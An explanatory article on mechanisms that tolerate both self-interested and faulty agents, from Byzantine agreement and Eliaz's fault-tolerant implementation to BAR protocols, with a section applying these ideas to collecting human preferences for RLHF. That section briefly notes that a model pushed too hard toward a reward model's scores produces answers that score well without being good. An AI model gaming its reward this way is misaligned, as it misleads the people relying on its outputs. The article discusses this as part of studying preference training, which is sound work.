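# Mechanisms that tolerate both self-interested and faulty agents, and their use in collecting preferences for AI training

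## What goes wrong when some agents are self-interested and others are faulty?

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests still reach a good collective result. Fault-tolerant computing, a branch of computer science, keeps a network of machines working when some of them break or come under an attacker's control. The two fields make different assumptions about participants. An auction theorist normally assumes that every bidder bids for their own gain. The designer of a fault-tolerant database assumes that each computer either runs its program correctly or may do anything.

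Many systems contain both self-interested and faulty participants, such as a file-sharing network, a backup service that runs on its members' own computers, or a paid crowd whose judgements a company uses to train an AI model. Most participants probably respond to incentives, but a few make mistakes, misunderstand the task or want to do damage. Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have been studying what a designer can guarantee when both kinds are present.

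### Basic concepts

An agent is any participant whose choices affect the result, such as a bidder, a voter, or a computer in a network. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns the agents' reports or actions into an outcome, and sometimes into payments. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he described a mechanism in 1960 as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In a sealed-bid auction, the messages are the bids, and the outcome is who gets the good and at what price.

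A social choice rule specifies which outcomes the designer considers acceptable for each possible set of preferences. "The good goes to whoever values it most" is one such rule. But the designer cannot see people's preferences and has to rely on what they report. If residents will share the cost of a bridge according to how much they say they want it, they have a reason to say they want it less than they do.

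A dominant strategy is one that is best for an agent whatever the others do. In a majority vote between two options, voting for the one you prefer is a dominant strategy. A mechanism is strategyproof if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone. A Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement, is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Everyone driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, but driving on the right is a bad idea if the others drive on the left.

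Designers generally want dominant strategies but often cannot have them. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, with three or more alternatives and no restriction on what people may prefer, the only strategyproof way to choose is to let one fixed person decide. Theorists responded by working with Nash equilibrium and related concepts, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Designers can achieve more this way, but an agent's best choice then depends on the other agents behaving as predicted.

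A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component may do anything, including giving different information to different parts of the system. A broken clock that sends noon to one computer and midnight to another has a Byzantine fault. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport) showed that one such fault can prevent agreement in a system of three processors, which engineers had assumed to be safe against a single failure. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) later explained the result with a story about an army, which gave the fault its name.

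In the story, generals camped around a city have to agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, and some of them may be traitors. In one case, there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave each lieutenant a different order, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal, and loyal lieutenants must obey a loyal commander. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received the order to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to larger armies and show that with ordinary messages, whose contents the sender fully controls, agreement is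 possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. If n is the number of agents and f is the largest number that may be faulty, n has to be at least 3f + 1.

### Three kinds of agent

To describe a mixed system one needs three types of agent. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, set them out for computers that belong to different owners, in what they call the Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational model, and the same types work for people:

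- A rational agent departs from the instructions when, and only when, this raises its own payoff.
- A faulty agent may do anything, through error, breakage, malice or aims that the designer does not know.
- An honest agent follows the instructions whatever the incentives.

One setting Aiyer and colleagues had in mind was a dormitory where students store backup copies of each other's files. A rational student deletes other people's files to free up disk space if nobody checks. A faulty student might lose the files because of a failing disk or destroy them out of spite. An honest student keeps the files whether or not anyone checks.

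Whether an agent counts as rational or faulty depends a good deal on what the designer knows about its aims. A designer who knows what an agent wants can predict what it will do and set the incentives accordingly. An agent with unusual aims may be rational and still count as faulty, because the designer can't predict its behaviour. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of early file-sharing networks. People who shared files got no files in return and ran some risk of a lawsuit, so nobody with the usual interests had a reason to share. Adar and Huberman found in 2000 that almost 70 per cent of users of the Gnutella network shared nothing, but that the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Halpern suggests that those people may have enjoyed providing everybody else's music.

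*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) gives a similar example from the Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon. According to Eliaz, Israeli Arab voters preferred Barak but abstained to punish him for mistreating them, even if that meant Sharon would win. The ballot gave them no way to express this wish. A designer who knows only how these voters rank the two candidates would see their abstention as a mistake.

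### Why each field covers only half the problem

An equilibrium in economics can break down when an agent acts against their own interest. Halpern gives the example of n people bargaining at a table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 each and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is a Nash equilibrium, and a strong one by the usual standards, because no group of any size gains by leaving together. But if one person leaves by mistake or in a temper, everyone who stays gets 0 instead of 2. A bargainer who expects someone else to leave therefore does better to leave too.

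Fault-tolerant computing has a different problem, which is that self-interest can produce more faults than it is designed to handle. Its guarantees hold while the number of faulty agents stays under a limit (a third of the total, in the generals' case), and every departure from the program counts as a fault. That is reasonable when one organisation owns all the machines and installs the software. But as Eliaz points out, nobody can program the people who take part in a mechanism, so they need a reason to comply. Aiyer and colleagues apply this to services with many owners, where a shortcut that benefits one selfish agent benefits the others too, so all n agents may take it. Designers should expect this situation, and a guarantee limited to one-third of agents doesn't cover it.

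They give an example from an existing protocol in which a group of computers keeps identical copies of a service. Each computer should normally pass on a signed copy of a request. The protocol also lets a computer send a signed timeout notice instead, so that the group does not get stuck when messages go missing. A selfish owner may prefer to send the notice, and the other computers would find it hard to prove that the notice was inappropriate. The protocol can tolerate this from a few machines, but if most owners do it, the service stops making progress even though every machine works.

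### A second-price auction with one faulty bidder

Eliaz uses the second-price auction to show that it is not enough to find rules under which nobody's incentives depend on what the others do. In this auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding your true value is a dominant strategy because your bid affects whether you win but not the price you pay if you do. The designer wants the good to go to the bidder who values it most.

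In a numerical version of his example, Anna values the good at 10, Ben at 8 and Carla at 5. If all three bid truthfully, Anna wins, pays 8 and gains 2. If Carla wrongly bids 12, she wins, pays Anna's bid of 10 for something worth 5 to her, and loses 5. Anna gets nothing, but she could not have done better, because to win she would have had to bid more than 12 and pay 12, a loss of 2. Ben would have lost 4 by winning. Truthful bidding is still the best that either of them can do, even if they don't know that any bidder is faulty.

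The good has nevertheless gone to the person who values it least. Not every mistake changes who wins. If Carla had bid 9, Anna would still have won, but she would have paid 9 instead of 8. But any faulty bid above the highest true value sends the good to the wrong person. A bid of 12 would do so even against two hundred truthful bidders, as long as none of them valued the good at more than 12.

A designer might make two separate guarantees. An incentive guarantee means that following the instructions stays best for rational agents whatever the faulty agents do. An outcome guarantee means that the result stays acceptable whatever the faulty agents do. The second-price auction has a very strong incentive guarantee, since truthful bidding remains best even if all the other bidders are faulty, but it has no outcome guarantee even if only one bidder is faulty.

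The opposite combination, an outcome guarantee without an incentive guarantee, is common in computing. The protocol with the timeout notices keeps the service correct despite a limited number of faulty machines, provided that the other owners run the program as written, but it gives them no particular reason to do so. In practice, such a guarantee depends on the non-faulty agents being honest.

A mechanism can sometimes handle both self-interest and faults. Suppose that the generals vote on whether to attack or retreat, and a trustworthy official counts the votes. Voting for the option you prefer is a dominant strategy. A few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case, Lamport and colleagues observe, neither decision could be called bad. This works because there are only two options. With three or more, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem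 largely rules out strategyproof voting, so the designer has to aim for a weaker guarantee. Eliaz found conditions under which mechanisms for a broad class of social choice rules can handle both problems, if agents know one another's preferences and few enough of them are faulty.

### How human preferences train an AI model

Developers of AI chatbots collect people's preferences on a large scale, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. The developer begins with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. Next, human raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these preferences to fit a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual assumption about how scores relate to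 choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) writes as P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here P is the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for question x, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the difference in scores into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point more should win about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points more about 88 per cent. The developer fits the reward model by choosing the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

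In the last step, the developer adjusts the language model (the "policy") to produce answers with higher scores. The raters do not have to be present, since the reward model can score any number of new answers in their place. As Lambert stresses, the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, and a developer who pushes too hard for high scores gets a model whose answers score well without being good. Developers therefore limit how far the model may drift from its starting point. Preference training is now one part of a longer process that includes training on example answers and on tasks where a program can check the result, but companies still pay people to rate answers. Anthropic says that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", in a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas,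 a site that compares platforms' policies.

If we treat preference collection as a mechanism, the raters are the agents, their comparisons are the messages, and the trained model is the outcome. The raters can include all three types of agent. A strategic (or rational) rater wants the finished model to behave in a certain way, or wants to earn the fee with less work. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) mentions raters who misreport to reinforce narratives favourable to their own views. For example, a rater who slightly prefers answers that lean towards his party might mark them as better every time, even when he thinks the other answer is superior, because he expects the remaining raters to pull the model the other way. A faulty rater may have misread the guidelines and marked the worse answer as better throughout. An honest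 rater reads both answers and marks the one she thinks is better, although a random click would earn the same fee.

Research on preference training has partly reproduced the division between the two older fields. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat raters as strategic and use mechanism design. They describe work on adversarial corruption, where an attacker manipulates some fraction of the comparisons, as a separate line of research with its own perspective and techniques.

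## How can a social choice rule be implemented when a few agents may be faulty?

A faulty bidder in a second-price auction leaves the other bidders' incentives intact but can change the result. Eliaz wanted mechanisms that protect both from faulty agents. In his model, the agents know one another's preferences, but the planner who chooses the outcome does not. Everyone knows that at most f of the n agents are faulty, but not which ones, exactly how many, or what they will do.

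He suggests picturing the agents in separate rooms, unable to talk to each other. The planner emails each agent the rules and a suggested action. Up to f agents may have missed, skimmed or misunderstood the email. An agent who read it properly has to decide whether to follow the suggestion, knowing that some of the others may not follow theirs.

### Fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, following the suggested strategy is best for each agent if all the others follow theirs. When a few agents may be faulty, an agent can't count on all the others to do so. Eliaz therefore defines a fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, in which following the suggested strategy is best whoever the faulty agents are and whatever they do, as long as the remaining agents follow theirs.

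Write aᵢ* for the action suggested to agent i, and g for the function that turns everybody's actions into an outcome. The suggested actions are a fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i, every alternative action aᵢ, every set M of at most f other agents, and every combination of actions a_M that they might take,

g(aᵢ*, a*_R, a_M) ≿ᵢ g(aᵢ, a*_R, a_M).

Here R is everyone outside M other than i, and ≿ᵢ means "agent i likes at least as much as".

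If f = 0, the set M is empty and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. If f = n − 1, M can contain all the other agents, so aᵢ* must be a best response to anything they might do, which makes it a weakly dominant strategy. Values of f in between give requirements of intermediate strength. For example, everyone staying at Halpern's bargaining table is a Nash equilibrium but doesn't meet the definition even for f = 1.

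Agents in such an equilibrium don't have to estimate how likely faults are or what form they will take, and the planner doesn't need to know the agents' beliefs about faults. But the requirement is severe, because a set of actions fails if even one far-fetched belief would make one agent want to deviate.

### The definition of implementation

In standard implementation theory, a mechanism implements a social choice rule if its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the outcomes the rule accepts. But faulty agents do not play their equilibrium actions, so the actual outcome may not be an equilibrium outcome. Eliaz therefore sets two requirements. Let p be the agents' true preferences and F(p) the set of outcomes the rule accepts for them.

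- The outcomes of the fault-tolerant Nash equilibria are exactly the outcomes in F(p).
- If up to f agents depart from any of these equilibria, in any way, the outcome is still in F(p).

The definition of equilibrium guarantees the incentives, and the second requirement guarantees the outcome. The second-price auction fails the second requirement even when f = 1. If the rule accepts only one outcome for each set of preferences, the second requirement means that no group of f agents can change the result.

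### Which rules qualify?

Eric Maskin had already answered this question for ordinary Nash equilibrium. His main condition, monotonicity, applies when a rule accepts outcome c under preferences p but not under preferences p′. It requires that at least one agent likes c at least as much as some other outcome b under p but strictly prefers b to c under p′. The planner needs such an agent because if the true preferences are p′ but everyone reports p, the planner will wrongly choose c unless someone has a reason to object.

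Because one person could be faulty, Eliaz strengthens the condition to what he calls k-monotonicity, where k is his letter for f. When the rule drops c, there must be a group of at least f + 1 agents and an outcome b such that everyone in the group liked c at least as much as b under p, and at least one of them strictly prefers b under p′. The other members don't need to have changed their minds. They are included so that an objection never depends on faulty agents alone, as the mechanism below shows.

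He gives an example with three agents, three outcomes a, b and c, and f = 1. The rule accepts every outcome that at least one agent ranks first. Agent 1 starts with the ranking a, b, c, while agents 2 and 3 have the ranking b, a, c, so the rule accepts a and b. Agent 1 then switches to b, a, c, and the rule accepts only b. This is consistent with ordinary monotonicity, since agent 1 used to prefer a to b and now prefers b to a. But 1-monotonicity requires a second agent who preferred a to b at the start, and agents 2 and 3 both preferred b. The rule is therefore monotonic but not 1-monotonic, because it accepted a based only on agent 1's ranking, and agent 1 may be faulty.

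The other condition, no-veto-power, also comes from Maskin. It requires the rule to accept any outcome that at least n − 1 agents consider at least as good as every other, so one dissenter can't block it.

By the theorem, a mechanism exists for every rule that satisfies k-monotonicity and no-veto-power, provided there are at least three agents and f < n/2 − 1. This bound is equivalent to n ≥ 2f + 3, so tolerating one faulty agent requires at least five agents, and tolerating two requires at least seven. In large groups, nearly half the agents can be faulty, compared with nearly a third in the Byzantine generals problem. Faults are easier to tolerate here because everyone reports directly to the planner, which prevents a faulty agent from telling different people different things.

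### The mechanism with five agents

Eliaz proves the theorem by constructing a mechanism that works for every such rule. Each agent announces everyone's full preferences, an outcome and a whole number. With n = 5 and f = 1, the planner then applies three clauses.

- Consensus: if at least four agents announce the same preferences and the same outcome, and the rule accepts that outcome for those preferences, the planner chooses it.
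- Objection: if exactly three agents agree in this way, the planner still chooses their outcome, unless the other two make a joint objection. They have to announce the same preferences and the same alternative outcome as each other. In addition, according to the preferences that the three announced, both objectors must like the three's outcome at least as much as their own alternative. If so, the planner chooses the alternative.
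- Integer game: in all other cases, the planner chooses the outcome proposed by whoever announced the largest number.

An example he uses elsewhere in the paper shows how this works. A planner has an apartment to give away and wants it to go to the person who values it most. Each participant would most like to get it personally. Failing that, they want it to go to the person who values it most, and they would rather the planner kept it than gave it to anyone else. Suppose the participants are Ada, Bo, Cem, Dana and Eve, and Dana values it most. The planner's rule satisfies no-veto-power because no two participants have the same favourite outcome. It also satisfies 1-monotonicity, because if Dana stops being the person who values the apartment most, the other four switch from preferring that she get it to preferring that the planner keep it.

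Suppose first that all five announce the true preferences and "Dana". If Bo is faulty and announces something else, the other four still agree, so Dana gets the apartment. Without the consensus clause, Bo could have changed the result.

Now suppose that Cem expects Bo to announce "give it to Cem". Cem would like this outcome, so he considers announcing the same thing. Three people would then support Dana and two would object, but the objection would fail. The planner rejects objections from people who would benefit according to the preferences that the three announced, and those preferences have Cem preferring to get the apartment himself rather than see Dana get it. Cem could help Bo object successfully only by supporting an outcome that he likes no better than Dana getting the apartment, so he has no reason to help.

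The same test allows an objection to a false announcement. Suppose all five falsely announce preferences under which Eve values the apartment most. Bo would rather the planner kept it. If he expects Cem to announce by mistake that the planner should keep it, he gains by announcing the same thing. Under the false preferences, both would rather Eve got the apartment than the planner kept it, so the objection passes the test and Eve does not get it. Since Bo could believe something about faults that makes him want to deviate, the false announcement is not a fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium.

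In Maskin's mechanism, which corresponds to f = 0, one objector is enough. Eliaz requires f + 1 objectors so that at least one of them is not faulty. The objectors must also be a minority, because otherwise the planner could not tell which side is making the claim and which is objecting. With four agents and one possible fault, for example, there could be two agents on each side. The bound on f follows from these two requirements.

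The integer game deals with wider disagreement. If two people say Dana, two say Eve and Bo names himself, the planner has no majority. Whoever announced the largest whole number then chooses the outcome. Anyone who dislikes the result would have done better to announce a larger number, and there is always a larger one, so such a disagreement can be an equilibrium only if nearly everyone is already getting what they want most.

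### Why the mechanism works

The first of the proof's two steps shows that the mechanism can produce every outcome the rule accepts. Suppose the rule accepts outcome c for the true preferences p, and everyone announces p, c and the number 0. If up to f agents deviate, at least n − f still agree and the outcome remains c. If one more agent deviates, the outcome can change only through the objection clause, which requires every objector to like c at least as much as the alternative under the announced preferences. Those preferences are the true ones, so the additional agent does not gain. The announcements therefore form a fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, and its outcome remains c despite up to f faults.

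The second step is to show that every fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium leads to an outcome that the rule accepts for the true preferences p. Suppose that the agents all announce p* and an outcome c* that the rule accepts for p* but not for p. By k-monotonicity, there are at least f + 1 agents who like c* at least as much as some outcome b according to p*, and one of them, say j, prefers b to c* according to p. If j believes that f of the others in this group are faulty and will all announce p and b, then j gains by joining them. So the original announcements were not a fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium.

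In the remaining equilibria, f + 1 deviations could set off the integer game. Eliaz shows that at least n − 1 agents could then get their favourite outcome, under some belief about the faulty agents, by announcing a large enough number. If these agents don't want to deviate, the equilibrium outcome must already be as good for them as any other, and so must every outcome within f deviations of the equilibrium. By no-veto-power, the rule accepts all of these outcomes.

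For rules that select a single outcome and satisfy no-veto-power, k-monotonicity is necessary as well as sufficient. For rules that can accept several outcomes, the necessary condition is weaker, because each agent in the group of f + 1 may compare b with a different accepted outcome. This is because an equilibrium can break down when agents change how they rank the outcomes that faults would lead to, even if nobody changes how they rank the equilibrium outcome.

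These conditions rule out dictatorship. A rule that always picks one person's favourite can be implemented in ordinary Nash equilibrium, but not when even one agent may be faulty, since that agent could be the dictator. Some more useful rules do satisfy the condition. Eliaz shows that the competitive market allocation in an economy where people trade goods does so for any f up to n − 1. The core, the set of allocations that no group could improve on by trading among themselves, does so at least for f = 1.

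### How much does the theorem deliver?

The mechanism relies on agents knowing one another's preferences, because each person announces everybody's preferences and the planner finds out the truth by comparing announcements. Agents may know this much if they are a few firms in one industry or the members of a small committee, but strangers rating AI answers are much less likely to. Eliaz describes one case that needs less knowledge. If all non-faulty agents have the same preferences, each knows the others' preferences from their own and has to announce only a single ranking. The faulty agents are then a minority with different, unknown preferences, which the planner does not intend to count.

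Integer games are also artificial. No organisation settles disputes by asking who can name the largest number, and agents have no best move because a larger number always exists. The general theorem relies on the integer game because it has to work for every rule that satisfies the two conditions, but Eliaz shows that a planner can do without it in particular settings. In his mechanism for the apartment, everyone names a winner and a group of participants. If four out of five name the same winner, that person gets the apartment. If only three do, the other two can redirect it by agreeing on somebody other than themselves. When opinions are more divided, the planner keeps the apartment unless there is a single largest group of at least two people who all name the same one of their members, and that member has named exactly that group. Nobody announces a number or other people's preferences,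 although the participants still have to know who values the apartment most. In his trading mechanism for the market allocation, when too many traders disagree, trade takes place only within groups whose members agree on the terms, and everyone else keeps what they had.

A more serious objection is that a lie can be an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the earlier case where all five participants falsely announce that Eve values the apartment most, Eve gets it. If they all believe that nobody is faulty, none of them has a reason to deviate, because one person alone can't change the result.

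No mechanism can avoid this problem for a rule that accepts one outcome at a time, unless the rule always picks the same outcome. When Eve values the apartment most, the mechanism must have an equilibrium that gives it to her, and by the definition of implementation, no single deviation can change that outcome. Suppose the participants take the same actions when Dana values it most. The protection against one faulty agent now also prevents any one honest agent from correcting the outcome, so these actions are a Nash equilibrium even though the apartment goes to the wrong person.

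Eliaz accepts that bad Nash equilibria can remain but argues that they are unstable. Agents who realize that faults are possible can sustain such an equilibrium only if they know what the others predict about the faulty agents, which is very hard to guess. A fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium requires no such predictions, so he thinks agents will tend to coordinate on one instead. He admits that critics could say his argument treats some beliefs as more reasonable than others.

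His reply has some force in the apartment example. If Bo objects to the lie and at most one other person departs from it, the worst that can happen is that Eve gets the apartment anyway, so Bo loses nothing by objecting. But he gains only if somebody else happens to make the same objection. If the participants are used to the lie and regard each other as reliable, it is not obvious that anyone would object. The reply is about which equilibrium people are likely to choose, and it includes no experiment or learning model to support it.

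Choosing a high value of f just to be cautious is unsafe. Eliaz points out that a mechanism that works when agents allow for f faults may fail when they allow for only f − 1. With fewer faults to consider, more sets of actions count as equilibria, and some of the additional ones may be bad. He assumes that f is common knowledge and compares the planner to an engineer who is hired to build a network and announces how many faults it can tolerate. The agents have to believe the announcement for this to work. He leaves open whether one mechanism could work for f and every smaller number.

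### Weaker conditions and less information

No-veto-power can be a strong demand, because a rule that satisfies it has to accept any outcome that n − 1 of the n people rank first, even if it is terrible for the remaining person. In *Faulty Nash Implementation in Exchange Economies with Single-peaked Preferences*, Doghmi and Ziad (2009) replace it with weaker conditions, combined with unanimity and variants of k-monotonicity. They apply their results to economies with single-peaked preferences, where each person has an ideal amount and likes an allocation less the further it is from that amount. In these economies, k-monotonicity is sufficient for implementation on its own, and for rules that select a single outcome it is also necessary.

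Doghmi and Ziad had earlier tried to relax the assumption that agents know everything about each other. In *Fault Tolerant Bayesian Implementation in Exchange Economies* (2007), they give each agent partial information about the state of the economy, which includes people's endowments and preferences. They define a corresponding equilibrium in which agents maximise their expected payoffs, and prove a similar theorem with the same bound on f.

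The theorem requires information to be non-exclusive, meaning that no agent is the only one to know something. This is quite demanding with faulty agents, because any group of at least f + 1 agents must still be able to work out the exact state by pooling their information after one member leaves. When f = 1, the group can be just two agents, so each must know the whole state alone. The theorem therefore does without complete information only when f is at least 2, which requires at least seven agents. When f = 2, any two agents must still know the whole state between them.

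### Safe implementation

Eliaz requires the outcome after a fault to be one that the rule would have accepted anyway. A planner may be satisfied with less, such as avoiding terrible outcomes when a few people make mistakes. In *Safe implementation*, Gavan and Penta (2025) let the planner specify two sets of outcomes for each state of the world. One contains the target outcomes, and the other, which is at least as large, contains the outcomes acceptable after deviations. A mechanism safely implements the rule if its Nash equilibrium outcomes are exactly the targets and every outcome within f deviations of an equilibrium is acceptable.

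Safe implementation also differs from his definition in using ordinary Nash equilibrium. It rules out bad Nash equilibria, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent who expects somebody else to make a mistake will still want to take the suggested action. If several rational agents deviate for this reason, the total number of deviations may exceed f, and the outcome guarantee would then no longer apply. Safe implementation therefore protects much better against unexpected deviations than against faults that other agents anticipate.

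The acceptable set also limits how the planner can use punishments. Gavan and Penta illustrate this with a competition authority and three firms, each a monopolist in its own country. The firms know whether demand in the third country is low, medium or high, but the authority does not. It wants to keep the status quo when demand is low and open the markets to competition when demand is medium or high. Without safety concerns, this rule is implementable in Nash equilibrium. But to stop the firms from colluding on the status quo when demand is high, the authority must be able to let the heavily indebted third firm go bankrupt. The firms could then also cause the bankruptcy by deviating when demand is low, which would be politically unacceptable. Without this threat, the authority has to keep the status quo at high demand as well.

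The general condition behind this example is comonotonicity. For a rule with a single target, it applies when the state changes and the target does not fall in any agent's ranking relative to the outcomes that were acceptable in the old state. The target must then stay the same, and every outcome that was acceptable before must remain acceptable. Unlike ordinary monotonicity, which depends on the agents' rankings of all outcomes, comonotonicity depends only on their rankings of the acceptable ones, because the planner can use only those as rewards and punishments. Gavan and Penta prove that comonotonicity and a stricter version of no-veto-power are together sufficient when there are at least three agents and f < n/2. Three agents are therefore enough for one deviation, whereas the theorem for fault-tolerant implementation needs five.

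The results depend heavily on how strictly the planner defines acceptable outcomes. If only the target is acceptable, a single-target rule can be safely implemented only if it chooses the same outcome in every state. The reason is the same one that produced the bad Nash equilibria in the apartment example, but here the definition forbids such equilibria. Rules with several targets are less restricted. Gavan and Penta give an example with four agents in which the rule accepts every outcome that at least half of them rank first, and a single deviation always leads to another accepted outcome. In some economies with divisible goods, the planner can also keep the result of deviations as close to the target as they like, though not exactly on it. The planner can also safely give the apartment to the person who values it most, provided that keeping it is always acceptable and there is always at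 least one further acceptable outcome.

If agents can have any preferences, even modest safety requirements become impossible to meet. Suppose there are at least two outcomes but no more outcomes than agents, and the planner only wants to ensure that nobody gets their worst outcome after a deviation. For some combination of preferences, every outcome is somebody's worst, so no outcome is acceptable. Gavan and Penta point out that this holds whatever theory of behaviour the planner uses. For Nash equilibrium, they also show that if a single-target rule selects each outcome in at least one state, it can be safe only if every outcome is acceptable in every state, which means the safety requirement excludes nothing.

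Eliaz's theorem assumes at least five agents to tolerate one fault, but this bound is sufficient, not necessary, since Gavan and Penta construct a rule for three agents that tolerates one fault. The same rule is not implementable in ordinary Nash equilibrium. In one of its two states, the rule rejects the outcome that all three agents like best. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium of their mechanism, but the equilibrium is not fault-tolerant, because if one agent makes a mistake, another gains by deviating. Eliaz had stated that any rule implementable with faults is also implementable in Nash equilibrium. This is true for rules that satisfy his sufficient conditions, but the example shows that it is not true in general.

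*Safe implementation in mixed Nash equilibrium* (Chopra, Gavan and Penta, 2026) has since extended the approach to equilibria in which agents may choose their actions at random. It shows that a variant of the condition, called set-comonotonicity, is necessary and, under mild restrictions on preferences, almost sufficient.

### Agents who fail at tasks or do not know their own inputs

In fault-tolerant implementation, the fault is in how an agent plays the mechanism. The similar term "fault tolerant mechanism design", associated with Porter and co-authors, refers to the different problem of assigning tasks to agents who may fail to complete them.

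*Mechanism design with uncertain inputs (to err is human, to forgive divine)* (Feige and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies agents who cannot report the truth because they do not know it. Each agent has one job to run on a shared machine before a deadline and reports how long it will take. If everyone knows the length of their own job, the scheduler can run the shortest jobs first and stop each one when its reported time is up. Reporting the true length is then a dominant strategy, and as many jobs as possible finish.

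This fails when owners are unsure how long their jobs will take. The owner of a short job has a reason to report a little extra time in case it overruns. The owner of a long job, who would not get a turn by reporting honestly, may as well report a short length and hope the job finishes in that time. The scheduler might then run the long jobs first and cut them all off before any finishes. Feige and Tennenholtz prove that a small amount of uncertainty can cause serious losses under any mechanism. Even if every job has only two possible lengths, one at most twice the other, in some cases the number of jobs that could finish grows without limit as n increases, while the expected number that do finish stays below a fixed constant.

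They therefore replace the goal of finishing as many jobs as possible with a guarantee for each agent. An agent's fair share is roughly the chance that their job would finish if all the other jobs were like it. With ten jobs and 100 hours of machine time, a job that certainly needs 20 hours has a fair share of one half, because five of ten such jobs would fit. Feige and Tennenholtz's scheduler gives every agent at least half of their fair share, which in this example is a chance of at least one quarter. Agents also have a dominant strategy of reporting honestly what they believe about their jobs.

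The guarantee holds even if all the other agents are malicious, so it needs no limit on f. This is possible because it is much weaker than the guarantee in fault-tolerant implementation. Each agent gets a reasonable chance of finishing, but the overall schedule may be far from optimal.

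## How do distributed systems stay correct with selfish and broken nodes?

The mechanisms discussed so far rely on a planner or scheduler who collects the agents' messages and carries out the result. A backup service that runs on its members' own computers has nobody in that role. The computers, or nodes, have to keep the records, check one another and punish cheats themselves, even though any of them may be selfish or broken.

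Aiyer and colleagues developed the Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational (BAR) model for services of this kind. It divides nodes into the rational, faulty and honest types introduced earlier. Under this model, a service must provide the two guarantees that fault-tolerant computing normally provides, safety and liveness, even if all the non-faulty nodes are selfish. Safety means that nothing wrong happens, such as two working nodes recording different versions of the same transaction, and liveness means that the service keeps making progress.

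A designer can aim for either of two standards. An incentive-compatible Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol provides safety and liveness and makes it best for every rational node to follow the instructions exactly. A BAR-tolerant protocol provides safety and liveness despite any deviation that rational nodes find profitable. Suppose a backup protocol asks members for their spare disk space, and selfish members understate it. If nobody loses a file as a result, the protocol can still be BAR-tolerant, but it is not incentive-compatible.

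Every incentive-compatible protocol of this kind is also BAR-tolerant, but not the other way round. Incentive compatibility, the stricter standard, lets the designer know what all the non-faulty nodes will do. Aiyer and colleagues used it for the core of their backup service.

### What the model assumes

Their protocols rely on five main assumptions:

- At most (n − 2)/3 of the n nodes are faulty.
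- A trusted authority controls who may join, and each member has a single identity tied to a cryptographic key.
- The designer knows what rational nodes value. They gain more from the service than they spend on storage, bandwidth and computing.
- Rational nodes expect the worst. Each assumes that the maximum number of nodes are faulty and that these will do whatever hurts it most.
- Rational nodes do not collude. Any nodes that do collude count as faulty.

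The limit on faults means that n must be at least 3f + 2, one more than in the Byzantine generals problem. The group needs the extra node because a member can have a conflict of interest. Members take turns proposing the next entry in a shared record. If a member is too slow, the others finish the turn without it and may record an empty entry. The slow member would prefer its own proposal to go through and could delay the process. The protocol therefore excludes it from the steps that finish the turn, so the group needs another node to take its place.

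Controlled membership prevents one person from joining under a hundred names and single-handedly exceeding the limit on faulty nodes. It also makes expulsion a real punishment, because an expelled member can't sign up again. Aiyer and colleagues had in mind groups such as 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations with refurbished computers. In the dormitory, the university's ID system could link each cryptographic key to a resident. A later section covers whether companies have similar control over the people who rate AI outputs.

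Assuming that nodes expect the worst makes the incentive requirement weaker than Eliaz's, because following the instructions only has to give a node the best result in the worst case. Aiyer and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that members value a reliable backup far more than the bandwidth it uses, so they will not accept any additional risk of losing the backup.

Counting colluders as faulty is simple, but even a small group can exceed the number of faulty nodes a system can tolerate. A group of 11 nodes can tolerate three faulty ones, so four colluders are too many. The next section covers equilibria that resist coalitions, which deal with such groups directly.

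### How nodes enforce the rules on one another

Misbehaviour is easiest to punish when it leaves signed evidence. Suppose Ben's computer signs a promise to store a file for Ana. When she asks for the file, it returns the wrong data, also signed. Anyone can compare the two messages and see that Ben's computer broke its promise. Aiyer and colleagues call such a pair of messages a proof of misbehaviour. These proofs deter members from deleting or altering other people's data, if the service punishes offenders.

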